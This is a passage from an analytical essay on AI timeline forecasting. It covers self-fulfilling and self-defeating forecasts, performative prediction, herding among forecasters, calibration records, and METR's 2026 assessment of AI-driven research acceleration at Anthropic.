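Such a number exists whenever R is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. If the forecaster announces 0%, the true chance can't be lower than her forecast, and if she announces 100%, it can't be higher. So at some forecast from 0% to 100%, the two must be equal. Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general theorem that covers several variables, but it also requires continuous reactions and variables that stay within limits.

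A government could easily break the continuity condition. Suppose a minister will restrict training as soon as the published forecast reaches 50%, which would cut the chance of the milestone from 60% to 30%. Any forecast below 50% makes the true chance 60%, and any other forecast makes it 30%, so no published number can be right. The problem disappears if the forecaster doesn't know exactly where the minister's threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a forecast of 48% is correct, because it has a 40% chance of triggering the restrictions and 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48.

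Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a more serious limit. In his model of markets under uncertainty, even an otherwise well-behaved economy may have no correct public prediction unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe her. In the first example, if governments only half believe her and so react half as strongly, the correct forecast is 50% instead of 43%. If they react a quarter as strongly, it is about 55%.

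More than one forecast can be correct when people's reactions push the outcome towards the prediction. Suppose investors will pay for the largest data centres only if the published forecast gives an AI milestone at least a 50% chance, and the milestone has a 70% chance with their money and a 30% chance without it. A published forecast of either 70% or 30% would then be correct, and the forecaster's choice between them would change how likely the milestone is.

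Palacio-Vera explains the difference by dividing people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible if a correct private forecast is possible. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast is possible even when a correct private one isn't. AI companies are trackers if they speed up because they expect their rivals to, and a government is a hermit if it leaves regulation to other countries because it expects them to regulate.

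### Updating until the forecast fits

Machine learning researchers call this kind of feedback performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more because it predicts he may default, which makes him more likely to default. A forecast is performatively stable if it is still the best forecast after people have reacted to it. When the forecast is a single probability scored with the Brier rule, a stable forecast is the same as Grunberg and Modigliani's correct public forecast, so 43% is stable in the first example.

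A forecaster could look for the stable forecast by publishing a number, seeing what happens and revising it. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this works if the scoring rule is smooth and curved enough, and if outcomes don't react too strongly to forecasts. With the Brier score, the last condition means that a ten-point change in the forecast always moves the true chance by less than ten points. In the first example, it moves the chance by four points, so a forecaster who starts at 60% would next publish 36%, then 46%, 42% and 43%.

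In the example of the minister whose threshold is unknown, a ten-point change in the forecast can change the true chance by fifteen points. A forecaster who starts at 50% will overcorrect by more with each revision until her forecasts alternate between 30% and 60%, even though a forecast of 48% would have been right throughout. In *Reflexive Prediction*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) distinguished between the existence of a correct forecast and the convergence of successive forecasts on it, correcting a philosopher who thought their theorem relied on convergence.

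*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that a stable forecast can also score badly. Suppose people's reactions are strongly self-fulfilling, so that when a forecaster publishes a probability p, the true chance becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. The only stable forecast is 50%, and its expected Brier score of 0.25 is worse than that of any other forecast. If she publishes 100%, the true chance becomes 90% and her expected score is 0.10. Forecasters normally get their best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe, but here she does better by claiming a certainty she knows is false.

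These methods suit a traffic app, which collects data every morning on how drivers reacted. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to any learning method that does about as well, averaged over many rounds, as the best fixed choice. An AI timeline forecaster has no such rounds to learn from, because the milestone hasn't arrived. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same forecast always produces the same reaction, but officials who have heard five warnings may ignore the sixth. The forecaster would do better to ask officials what they would do at different probabilities and solve for the stable forecast directly.

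### Stories that spread like diseases

Most people hear a story about a forecast, such as "a former OpenAI researcher thinks AI will take over in 2027", and never read the probability distribution behind it. Shiller (2017) argued in *Narrative Economics* that stories like this spread by contagion and can help cause booms and recessions.

Shiller, an economist, borrows a model of epidemics from 1927. Let S be the share of people who haven't heard the story, I the share who are spreading it and R the share who have lost interest. If c is the contagion rate and r the forgetting rate, the shares change over time as follows:

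dS/dt = −cSI, dI/dt = cSI − rI, dR/dt = rI.

The number of people telling the story grows as long as cS is greater than r, where c is the contagion rate, S is the share of the population who haven't heard the story, and r is the forgetting rate. If c is 0.28 a week and r is 0.14 a week, the number telling it doubles about every five weeks at first. This number peaks at about 15% of the population, and about 80% eventually hear the story.

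His evidence is mostly historical. He treats the Great Depression and the recession of 2007–2009 as partly the results of the stories people told at the time. Another example is the Laffer curve, a diagram used to argue that cutting taxes can raise revenue. According to Conversable Economist's *Narrative Economics and the Laffer Curve* (2017), the economist Arthur Laffer reputedly introduced the curve in 1974, but it became famous only a few years later, after a journalist described him sketching it on a restaurant napkin.

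Experiments in marketing, health and charity show that people respond strongly to stories. But Shiller knew of no controlled experiment showing that stories cause recessions, and he admitted that recessions may instead cause the stories. Portes (2020), in *Book Review*, made this his main objection to Shiller's later book on the subject. He also found little in the book that would help test the theory or predict a crisis.

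Shiller compares predicting contagion rates to predicting which films will succeed. Early data don't help much because nearly everyone is in S at first, so the story grows at a rate of c − r and observers can measure only the difference between the two rates. A story with a contagion rate of 1.54 and a forgetting rate of 1.40 initially grows exactly as fast as the one above, but only about 18% of people ever hear it. A forecaster can use the model to explain how attention to AI could surge and collapse, but not to estimate the probability of either.

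### What AI forecasts may have changed

At least one AI forecast has reached people with the power to act on it. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*. A politician who believes that superhuman AI is two years away might want to slow its development or build it before China does. There is no good evidence that *AI 2027* has had either effect.

In their November post, Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which would keep the system from arriving that year. The forecast and the appeal are consistent because the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

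The condition doesn't cover readers who react by speeding up. The post warns that China could probably steal the method for training such a system, and perhaps the system itself. This warning might convince some American officials that they need better security and a pause, and others that they need a bigger lead.

The group doesn't seem to expect much of a reaction. When Axios asked about the group's plan to delay superintelligence, Kokotajlo replied that it was still worth recommending a good policy to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. If he is right about the audience, the group's forecasts barely affect when superintelligence arrives, and the group can safely ignore that effect.

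Statements from people who run laboratories may have a larger effect, because these people also control budgets. Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", argues for going more slowly. But an investor could take it as news from a well-informed source that powerful AI is close, and put more money in.

Laboratories also announce target dates. OpenAI, for example, wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It can assign staff and computing power to that goal, so announcing the target may help OpenAI meet it. Biggs wouldn't count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because his definition requires someone involved to misunderstand the cause, and everyone knows that companies set targets to meet them. Other forecasters can reasonably treat the target as evidence of OpenAI's plans, but it is weaker evidence of how hard the problem is.

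Some public statements are partly meant to produce a reaction. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by May 2026 he was suggesting about 2030 or sooner. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he has since moved to 2028 or 2029. The article also reports that he acknowledged using some urgent language to encourage governments, economists and the public to take AI more seriously. That acknowledgment concerns his tone and doesn't show that he moved his dates for effect. But readers who suspect that he did will discount his forecasts, and he would then have trouble getting a sincere warning believed.

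### How newspapers exaggerated a retreat

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later between April 2025 and January 2026, but several newspapers made the change look larger than it was. They compared 2027, the year the group had considered most likely, with new medians or with dates calculated from median inputs. The AI Futures Project lists the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror among those that made this mistake. The Guardian's headline said that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity".

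Kokotajlo's actual median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

| Comparison | Earlier figure | Later figure | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old median with new median | 2028 | December 2030 | About two and a half years |
| Old most likely year with new median | 2027 | December 2030 | About three and a half years |

The delay in the table's second row is a year too long, because when *AI 2027* came out, the median was already later than the most likely year. Some articles also attributed dates to Kokotajlo that the group's website had calculated from Lifland's inputs.

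The group accepted part of the blame because it had not prominently displayed its old medians or its new most likely years. It has since added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword and changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs first. Shiller observes that stories change as people retell them but keep the part that makes them contagious, which in this case was the year 2027. The group might also have avoided some of the confusion by leaving the year out of the title.

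The group moved its dates earlier again in April, August and November, so anyone who concluded from the headlines that the danger had receded would have had to reconsider within months. The headlines may have made some officials less willing to act in the meantime, but nobody has checked.

### Many forecasters and one report

Within days of METR publishing its report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, many forecasters moved their dates earlier. Zvi discusses the AI Futures Project, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board. Mother Jones reports that some people who had been more sceptical partly changed their minds. Nobody has published a count of the forecasters who moved their dates, or of those who read the report and didn't.

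If a report contains good evidence, everyone who reads it should revise their forecasts in the same direction. Forecasters are herding only when they revise their forecasts because others have, which can make them far too confident.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3. A report persuades her to triple the odds, which raises her forecast to 50%. Then she notices that four colleagues have raised their forecasts too, and she multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each of them, reaching about 84%. If her colleagues had read only the same report, she should have stayed near 50%.

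The people involved also know one another well. Mother Jones describes the field as a "small world" and cites Christiano's marriage to Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. One of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Friends who discuss the same evidence will probably make some of the same mistakes, though none of this shows that anyone was dishonest.

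Shared mistakes greatly reduce what a crowd of forecasters can add. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, averaging them is as good as averaging

1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.6, ten forecasters are worth about 1.6 independent ones, and no number of additional forecasters would raise this above 1.7.

The November forecasts are probably highly correlated, because the forecasters relied on METR's report, from which Anthropic had removed the most important evidence. If the hidden data are misleading, all the forecasts will be too early. They still contain some independent information, since the forecasters chose their own methods and started from different dates. But someone who has already read the report shouldn't treat each revised forecast as further confirmation of it.

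Zvi objects that many of these people should have updated their views months sooner, because Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were progressing. He also worries that some of them are now overreacting. Both could be true if forecasters wait for a source their colleagues trust and then all update at once.

A forecaster could make her contribution clearer by saying what she would have believed without the report. Evidence that points the other way is also a useful test. An OpenAI study published later in November found only a small increase in the rate of progress of its models. Forecasters who follow the evidence should have moved their timelines at least slightly later in response, whether or not their friends did.

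### How to score a warning that worked

If the milestone doesn't arrive by 2030, the forecaster whose published 60% lowers the true chance to 36% gets a Brier score of 0.36. She would have scored 0.18 if she had published 43%. If she presented 60% as her all-things-considered forecast, she deserves the worse score because she should have allowed for the reaction, even though she was right about what would have happened if she had kept quiet.

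The forecaster can avoid the problem by publishing both numbers, 60% if nobody reacts and 43% allowing for the reaction. Readers can score the 43% whatever happens, but they can't score the 60% once governments have reacted. She shouldn't get credit for the 60% just because they did.

A warning can make a milestone much less likely and still probably not be the reason it failed to arrive. The milestone would have failed to arrive in 40 out of 100 futures without her warning, and fails to arrive in 64 with it. If the warning never speeds the milestone up, it made the difference in 24 of those 64 futures, or about 38%.

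People still disagree about why the millennium bug caused few serious failures. Companies and governments spent heavily before 2000 on fixing computers that might misread the new date, and some people credit these repairs. Others point out that countries that spent much less also had few failures, although those countries often depended less on computers and could use software that others had already fixed.

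A forecaster who warns of a disaster can claim success whatever happens, like the prophet Merton described. If the disaster happens, she can say she was right, and if it doesn't, she can say people listened to her. To claim credit for a warning, she should be able to name the decision it changed, give evidence that the people who made that decision were responding to her, and show that it was large enough to affect the outcome.

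### Private and time-stamped forecasts

A forecaster who doesn't want to influence events can keep her forecast secret until they are over. To prove later that she hasn't altered it, she can add random characters to the text, run it through a standard program that turns it into a short code, and publish only the code. Nobody can work out the forecast from the code, but once she reveals the text, anyone can run the same program and check that the codes match.

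A sealed forecast of 60% could be correct in the example, since governments can't react to a number they haven't seen. But the forecaster would still have to allow for how governments react to everyone else's forecasts. Sealing the forecast also makes it useless as a warning, because the people who could act on it won't see it in time.

When a public forecast has a reliable date, nobody can quietly change it afterwards. Readers can also see who revised their forecasts before a report and who revised them after it, but the date does not stop people from reacting to what they read.

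Both methods allow a forecaster to hide her failures. For example, she could seal a separate forecast for every year from 2027 to 2040 and later open only the one that came true. To prevent this, a third party should hold all her forecasts and open every one on a date fixed in advance.

Groups can also use sealed forecasts to reduce herding. Each member submits a number before seeing anyone else's, and the organizer publishes them all together, so nobody can copy a respected colleague. The forecasts may still be similar because the members have read the same report.

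## How well calibrated forecasters are, in general and on AI

Some people forecast political events much better than others, and training helps. The best evidence comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams gave daily probabilities for events such as a country leaving the eurozone by a given date. The Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, did so much better than the other four that IARPA dropped them after two years.

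### What practice achieves

The project randomly assigned thousands of volunteers to work alone or in teams, and to receive training or not. Random assignment let researchers distinguish the effect of training on people's forecasting from the possibility that better forecasters had signed up for it.

The training took less than an hour. It taught people to start from how often similar events happen, to average several estimates and to watch for common biases. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Welton Chang and colleagues, 2016) found that the training improved Brier scores by 6–11%. Teamwork helped more. In the first year, teams were 23% more accurate on average than people working alone, according to *Superforecasting* (2015), a book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner.

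Feedback probably helped too, but the tournament had no group without feedback for measuring how much, because everyone learned their scores as questions closed. People who made more forecasts were more accurate, but this could be because practice helps or because more motivated people are better forecasters anyway.

At the end of the first year, the project put its top 2% into separate teams and called them superforecasters. These 58 people had averaged a Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.37 for everyone else. (The project added the errors on "yes" and "no" together, so its scores are twice as large as the ones used so far.) The project had picked them for those scores, so some of the gap was luck, but the gap widened in later years. Superforecasters' forecasts 300 days before a question closed were also more accurate than other people's at 100 days.

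The project gained more accuracy by combining forecasts and then pushing the result towards 0 or 100%. Suppose ten people who know different things each say 70%. Together they know more than any one of them, so the combined forecast can be higher than 70%. One way to raise it is to square the odds, which turns 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or about 84%. This works well when people have different evidence, but it makes a shared mistake worse.

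Long-term forecasts have been tested much less than short-term ones. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored experts' estimates, made in 1988 and 1997, of the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that borders would change over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster over longer horizons on subjects where specialists had no advantage even in the short run.

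The researchers chose things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. A forecast that borders won't change will usually be correct, even 25 years ahead. AI changes within months, so these results are only weak evidence about AI timelines.

The habits from the training should still help an AI forecaster, but she has no past Automated Coders from which to calculate a base rate, and her forecasts aren't scored regularly enough for her to learn that she is too cautious. She can practise on smaller questions that close sooner, such as next year's test scores or company revenues. How much this improves her forecast of the Automated Coder milestone depends on whether she makes the same mistakes on both kinds of question.

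Most AI systems that now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions are specialized ones built by forecasting companies, though Astral Codex Ten reports that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind. But AI forecasters, like human ones, seem to underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, but OpenAI announced a solution to one in September.

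### Early predictions and a mathematics contest

In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, which is soon enough to be interesting but late enough that the predictor probably won't have to answer for it.

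Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Katja Grace later found that this result came from a spreadsheet mistake, and both accepted her correction. Their review is still good evidence that people have long made weak predictions about AI, but not that experts predict no better than others.

More recent forecasts suggest that it does. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of catastrophes and some nearer-term events. One question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the AI experts 8.6%. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold-medal cutoff.

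The institute compared three other forecasts with AI results on the tests MATH and MMLU, which had also surprised Lifland, and QuALITY, which measures understanding of long texts.

| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Observed result on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Observed result on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Observed result on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
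| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' average log score was 2.60 and the experts' was 1.55, where lower is better. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But faster progress in AI makes all four results more likely. If a single cause had decided them all, the chance could have been as high as 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Their forecasts were bad either way, but the four misses may be little more evidence of poor calibration than a single miss would be.

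Combining the forecasts as the Good Judgment Project did would have made them less accurate. Squaring the odds would have lowered the experts' 8.6% forecast for the gold medal to 0.9%.

Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed in public about the olympiad. In 2022 Christiano gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Yudkowsky's forecast scores better, but both thought AI would probably not win gold by then.

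### The scored forecasts

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, compared its forecasts and several others with what happened. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had mostly been slightly too optimistic.

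AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, gives a less flattering record of company leaders. It uses AI models to check some of its verdicts, so they deserve some caution. The table combines both records with the older forecasts. FrontierMath is the set of very hard mathematics problems that Bengio and colleagues followed, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests AI on competitive programming.

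| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines able to do any human work within 20 years | Not by 1985 | Too fast |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher | 2016 | AI better than radiologists within five years, so stop training them | Number of American radiologists rose | Too fast on jobs |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | July 2025 | Too slow |
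| AI experts | 2022 | 8.6% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | July 2025 | Too slow |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | No | Too fast |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | Dec 2024 | Median of about 2054 for solving a problem like the Millennium ones | Solution announced Sept 2026, not yet verified | Probably too slow |
| Sam Altman | Jan 2025 | AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Ledger's verdict: missed | Too fast |
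| Dario Amodei | Mar 2025 | AI writes 90% of code within about six months | Ledger's verdict: missed | Too fast |
| *AI 2027* | Apr 2025 | Leading company earns $38 billion a year by Sept 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| *AI 2027* | Apr 2025 | Overall pace of the scenario | 65%, later 70–90%, of that pace | Too fast |
| Todd, on LEAP | 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by Sept 2026 | Too slow |
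| Todd, on LEAP | 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too slow |
| Most forecasters, LEAP | 2025 | AI helps with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Too slow |
| Most forecasters, LEAP | 2025–26 | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in Apr 2026 | Too slow |
| Superforecasters | 2025–26 | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too slow |
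| Ryan Greenblatt | For 2026 | AI speeds up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times | About double the old pace, mostly because of AI, on METR's estimate | Too slow |

Todd forecast higher FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro scores than most of the panel, so most of the others missed by even more. His FrontierMath figures are consistent with the earlier report by Bengio and colleagues, which gave a best score of about 25% during 2025, before the late jump to 40%. The two revenue figures are also consistent, since one covers a single company and the other covers two.

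Nobody can yet mark the AI Impacts forecast as wrong, because mathematicians may take years to confirm OpenAI's solution to the Millennium problem. OpenAI says it has since solved hundreds of other open problems, but a company's claim about its own model is weaker evidence than a checked proof. Todd had given such a solution to a Millennium problem a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had expected rapid progress, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

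Todd made five formal forecasts that he could score. Three results fell inside his ranges, and two fell far outside because progress was faster than he expected. If his ranges were meant to contain 80% of results, we would expect four of the five to fall inside. But a well-calibrated forecaster would get three or fewer inside about 26% of the time, so his ranges could still be reasonable. It is more worrying that both misses were in the same direction as almost everyone else's.

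Astral Codex Ten found two explanations among the experts. Some think forecasters had one piece of bad luck that affected every AI question, so their next forecasts won't necessarily be too slow. Others blame the usual method. Good forecasters start from how often similar things happened before and adjust slightly, but people who trusted a big idea, such as the steady gains from more computing power, did better on AI. A few years of correlated results can't show which explanation is right, but forecasters who still rely on old base rates should at least explain why those rates apply.

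### How close *AI 2027* came

The *AI 2027* team has graded its own scenario twice. Early in 2026 it calculated that progress on the things it could measure had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. The figure had risen to 70–90% by August, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Todd repeats the later figure and considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period.

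At 70–90% of the scenario's pace, the world in August 2026, 16 months after publication, looked like the scenario's world after 11 to 14 months, so it was two to five months behind. The scenario put its superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. If the ratio stayed constant, the coder would arrive between late May and late December 2027, or in March 2028 at the earlier figure of 65%.

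These dates rest on the assumption that one ratio can describe progress, but progress in the scenario keeps accelerating, and the separate measures give different results. The leading company's revenue of about $65 billion in September was 1.7 times the forecast. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, and at that rate the lead amounts to less than three months of growth.

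The group found in November that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. This doesn't contradict the August grading, because AI could be behind the scenario on the average of many measures while being ahead on one of them. The evidence had also changed, because METR's report came out between the two calculations.

The team has an obvious interest in its own grades, though 65% was not a flattering result. The group's median forecasts were later than the dates in the scenario it wrote, so the scenario can be somewhat too fast while those medians turn out too late.

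### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders usually judge AI progress by the models companies release. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied what was happening inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much faster the company's models are improving and how much of the speedup is due to AI.

METR's team was the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, records of training and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and figures for spending on AI agents. METR interviewed about 15 key employees. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic refused a few of its requests for information.

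By one estimate, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which implies that the company made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two. The estimate comes from a single index that combines many test scores, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The 95% confidence interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, understates METR's uncertainty. It covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. With models from all developers included, the estimate was only 1.4.

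METR also gave an overall judgement, based partly on evidence besides the index. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer to 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. News reports often described the earlier period as "a year ago", but it lasted 19 months.

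Anthropic had published lower figures. Its technical document for the Haiku 5.5 model gave a speed-up of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. In a public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa writes that a private version of that report put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

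METR reviewed both versions and said the public one understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

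### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace of progress has doubled, the other 20% alone would have raised it to 1.2 times the old pace. METR had no decisive evidence for this split, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

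In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. (EconoTimes gives 12 as the highest answer, but Brinsa and The Indian Express describe it as an average.) METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and a faster employee may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the rate of overall progress has doubled, we should expect a large speed-up of individual work. Suppose better algorithms and more training compute used to contribute equally to progress. If compute keeps growing at its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the total rate to double, because 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. If algorithms used to contribute twice as much as compute, they would need to improve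 2.5 times as fast.

Improving algorithms takes both people's work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, progress grows with the square root of each. Doubling progress with the same computing power therefore takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra roughly guesses ten times as much work.

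Cotra's estimate is close to the 12 from the polls, but the agreement adds little support, because METR considered the polls very weak and her result depends heavily on the square root. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the full version. She also thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy, though the company had said only that it "may imminently" do so.

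### Reasons to doubt the estimate

METR listed reasons why its estimate of the acceleration could be wrong in either direction, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints them in German. The true acceleration could be smaller if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, or because the index mostly measures tasks whose results are easy to check. It could be larger if growth has sped up again very recently, or if the index understates how much more useful the models have become.

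The most important limit is the evidence that Anthropic removed. METR wrote that without it, the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions and defended the removals. According to ETV Bharat, he also promised a report with the company's own analysis, but that would not be an outside check.

Epoch AI reports that the best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024. Anthropic could still have doubled its pace, because public data leave out unreleased models and a company that started behind can improve faster than the frontier while it catches up. This may be why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 with all developers included. A forecaster shouldn't assume that the whole industry is moving twice as fast as before.

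METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion. Its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

### Why the forecasts were too slow

Many forecasters seem to have wrongly assumed that AI progress would continue at its older, slower rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on its index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, at about the time companies began to train models to reason. In early 2025 nobody could be sure the faster rate would last. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, and that progress stayed on the new trend.

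We can roughly calculate how much this threw off his forecast. Epoch AI puts growth at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models, so a forecaster who averaged the two would expect 10. That forecaster would predict a rise of 17.5 points from March 2025 to the end of 2026, while the faster trend gives 24.5. The 7-point gap equals six months of progress at the faster rate. Better evidence was available by April 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several curves on data they hadn't been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

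Todd also misread how test scores grow. A rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. A forecaster who sees a score go from 2% to 4% in six months may expect 6% and then 8%, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 8% and then 16%. Doubling can't continue near 100%, but expecting the same gain each time can make a small early rise look much less important than it is.

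Revenue forecasts can go wrong in a similar way. Todd estimates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has grown at a rate of eightfold a year so far in 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company earns $20 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another earns $5 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.8-fold in the first year and 6.2-fold in the second, although each company's growth rate stays the same. Someone who extrapolated only from the combined revenue would forecast too little growth.

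Corrections for regulation, war or other unmodelled factors probably explain much less. If the superforecasters of 2022 had cut their olympiad forecast by a fifth to allow for disruptions, their forecast before the cut would have been 2.9% instead of 2.3%. Even if they had cut it by half, they would have started from only 4.6%, so their mistake must have been mostly about the technology.

For most of the other forecasts, we can't tell how much the forecaster adjusted for factors they couldn't model. When Todd chose a point between two trends, he may have been unsure which trend was right, or he may have been allowing for obstacles he couldn't name. He and the rest of the panel each published only one number. The AI Futures Project is a rare exception because it publishes its model's output beside its forecasters' own dates.

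The unmodelled factors could also have moved faster than people expected. AI's help with AI research is the best candidate, but the dates limit how much it can explain. METR's acceleration began in October 2025, after the olympiad gold medal. Within three months of that start, AI had passed Todd's forecasts for the end of 2026 on both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. AI's help better explains the progress of 2026, including the results in mathematics. Strong revenue also paid for more computing power, but nobody has measured how much lower the scores would have been without it.

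We can't learn from the 2022 to 2026 forecasting record how to allow for a binding limit on AI or a collapse in funding, because neither happened in those years. Forecasters who left out these possibilities did well partly because neither occurred. Someone who now removes them from her forecast because earlier forecasts were too slow would be misjudging why those forecasts were wrong.

### Forecasts of fast deployment

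Predictions about how quickly AI would change work have often failed in the other direction. When Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, he was making a claim about both what AI could do and what hospitals would need. AI Forecast Ledger graded him on the second. The number of American radiologists rose by about 17% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and researchers expect the shortage to continue. These figures show that AI didn't replace radiologists, but they don't measure how well it can read a scan.

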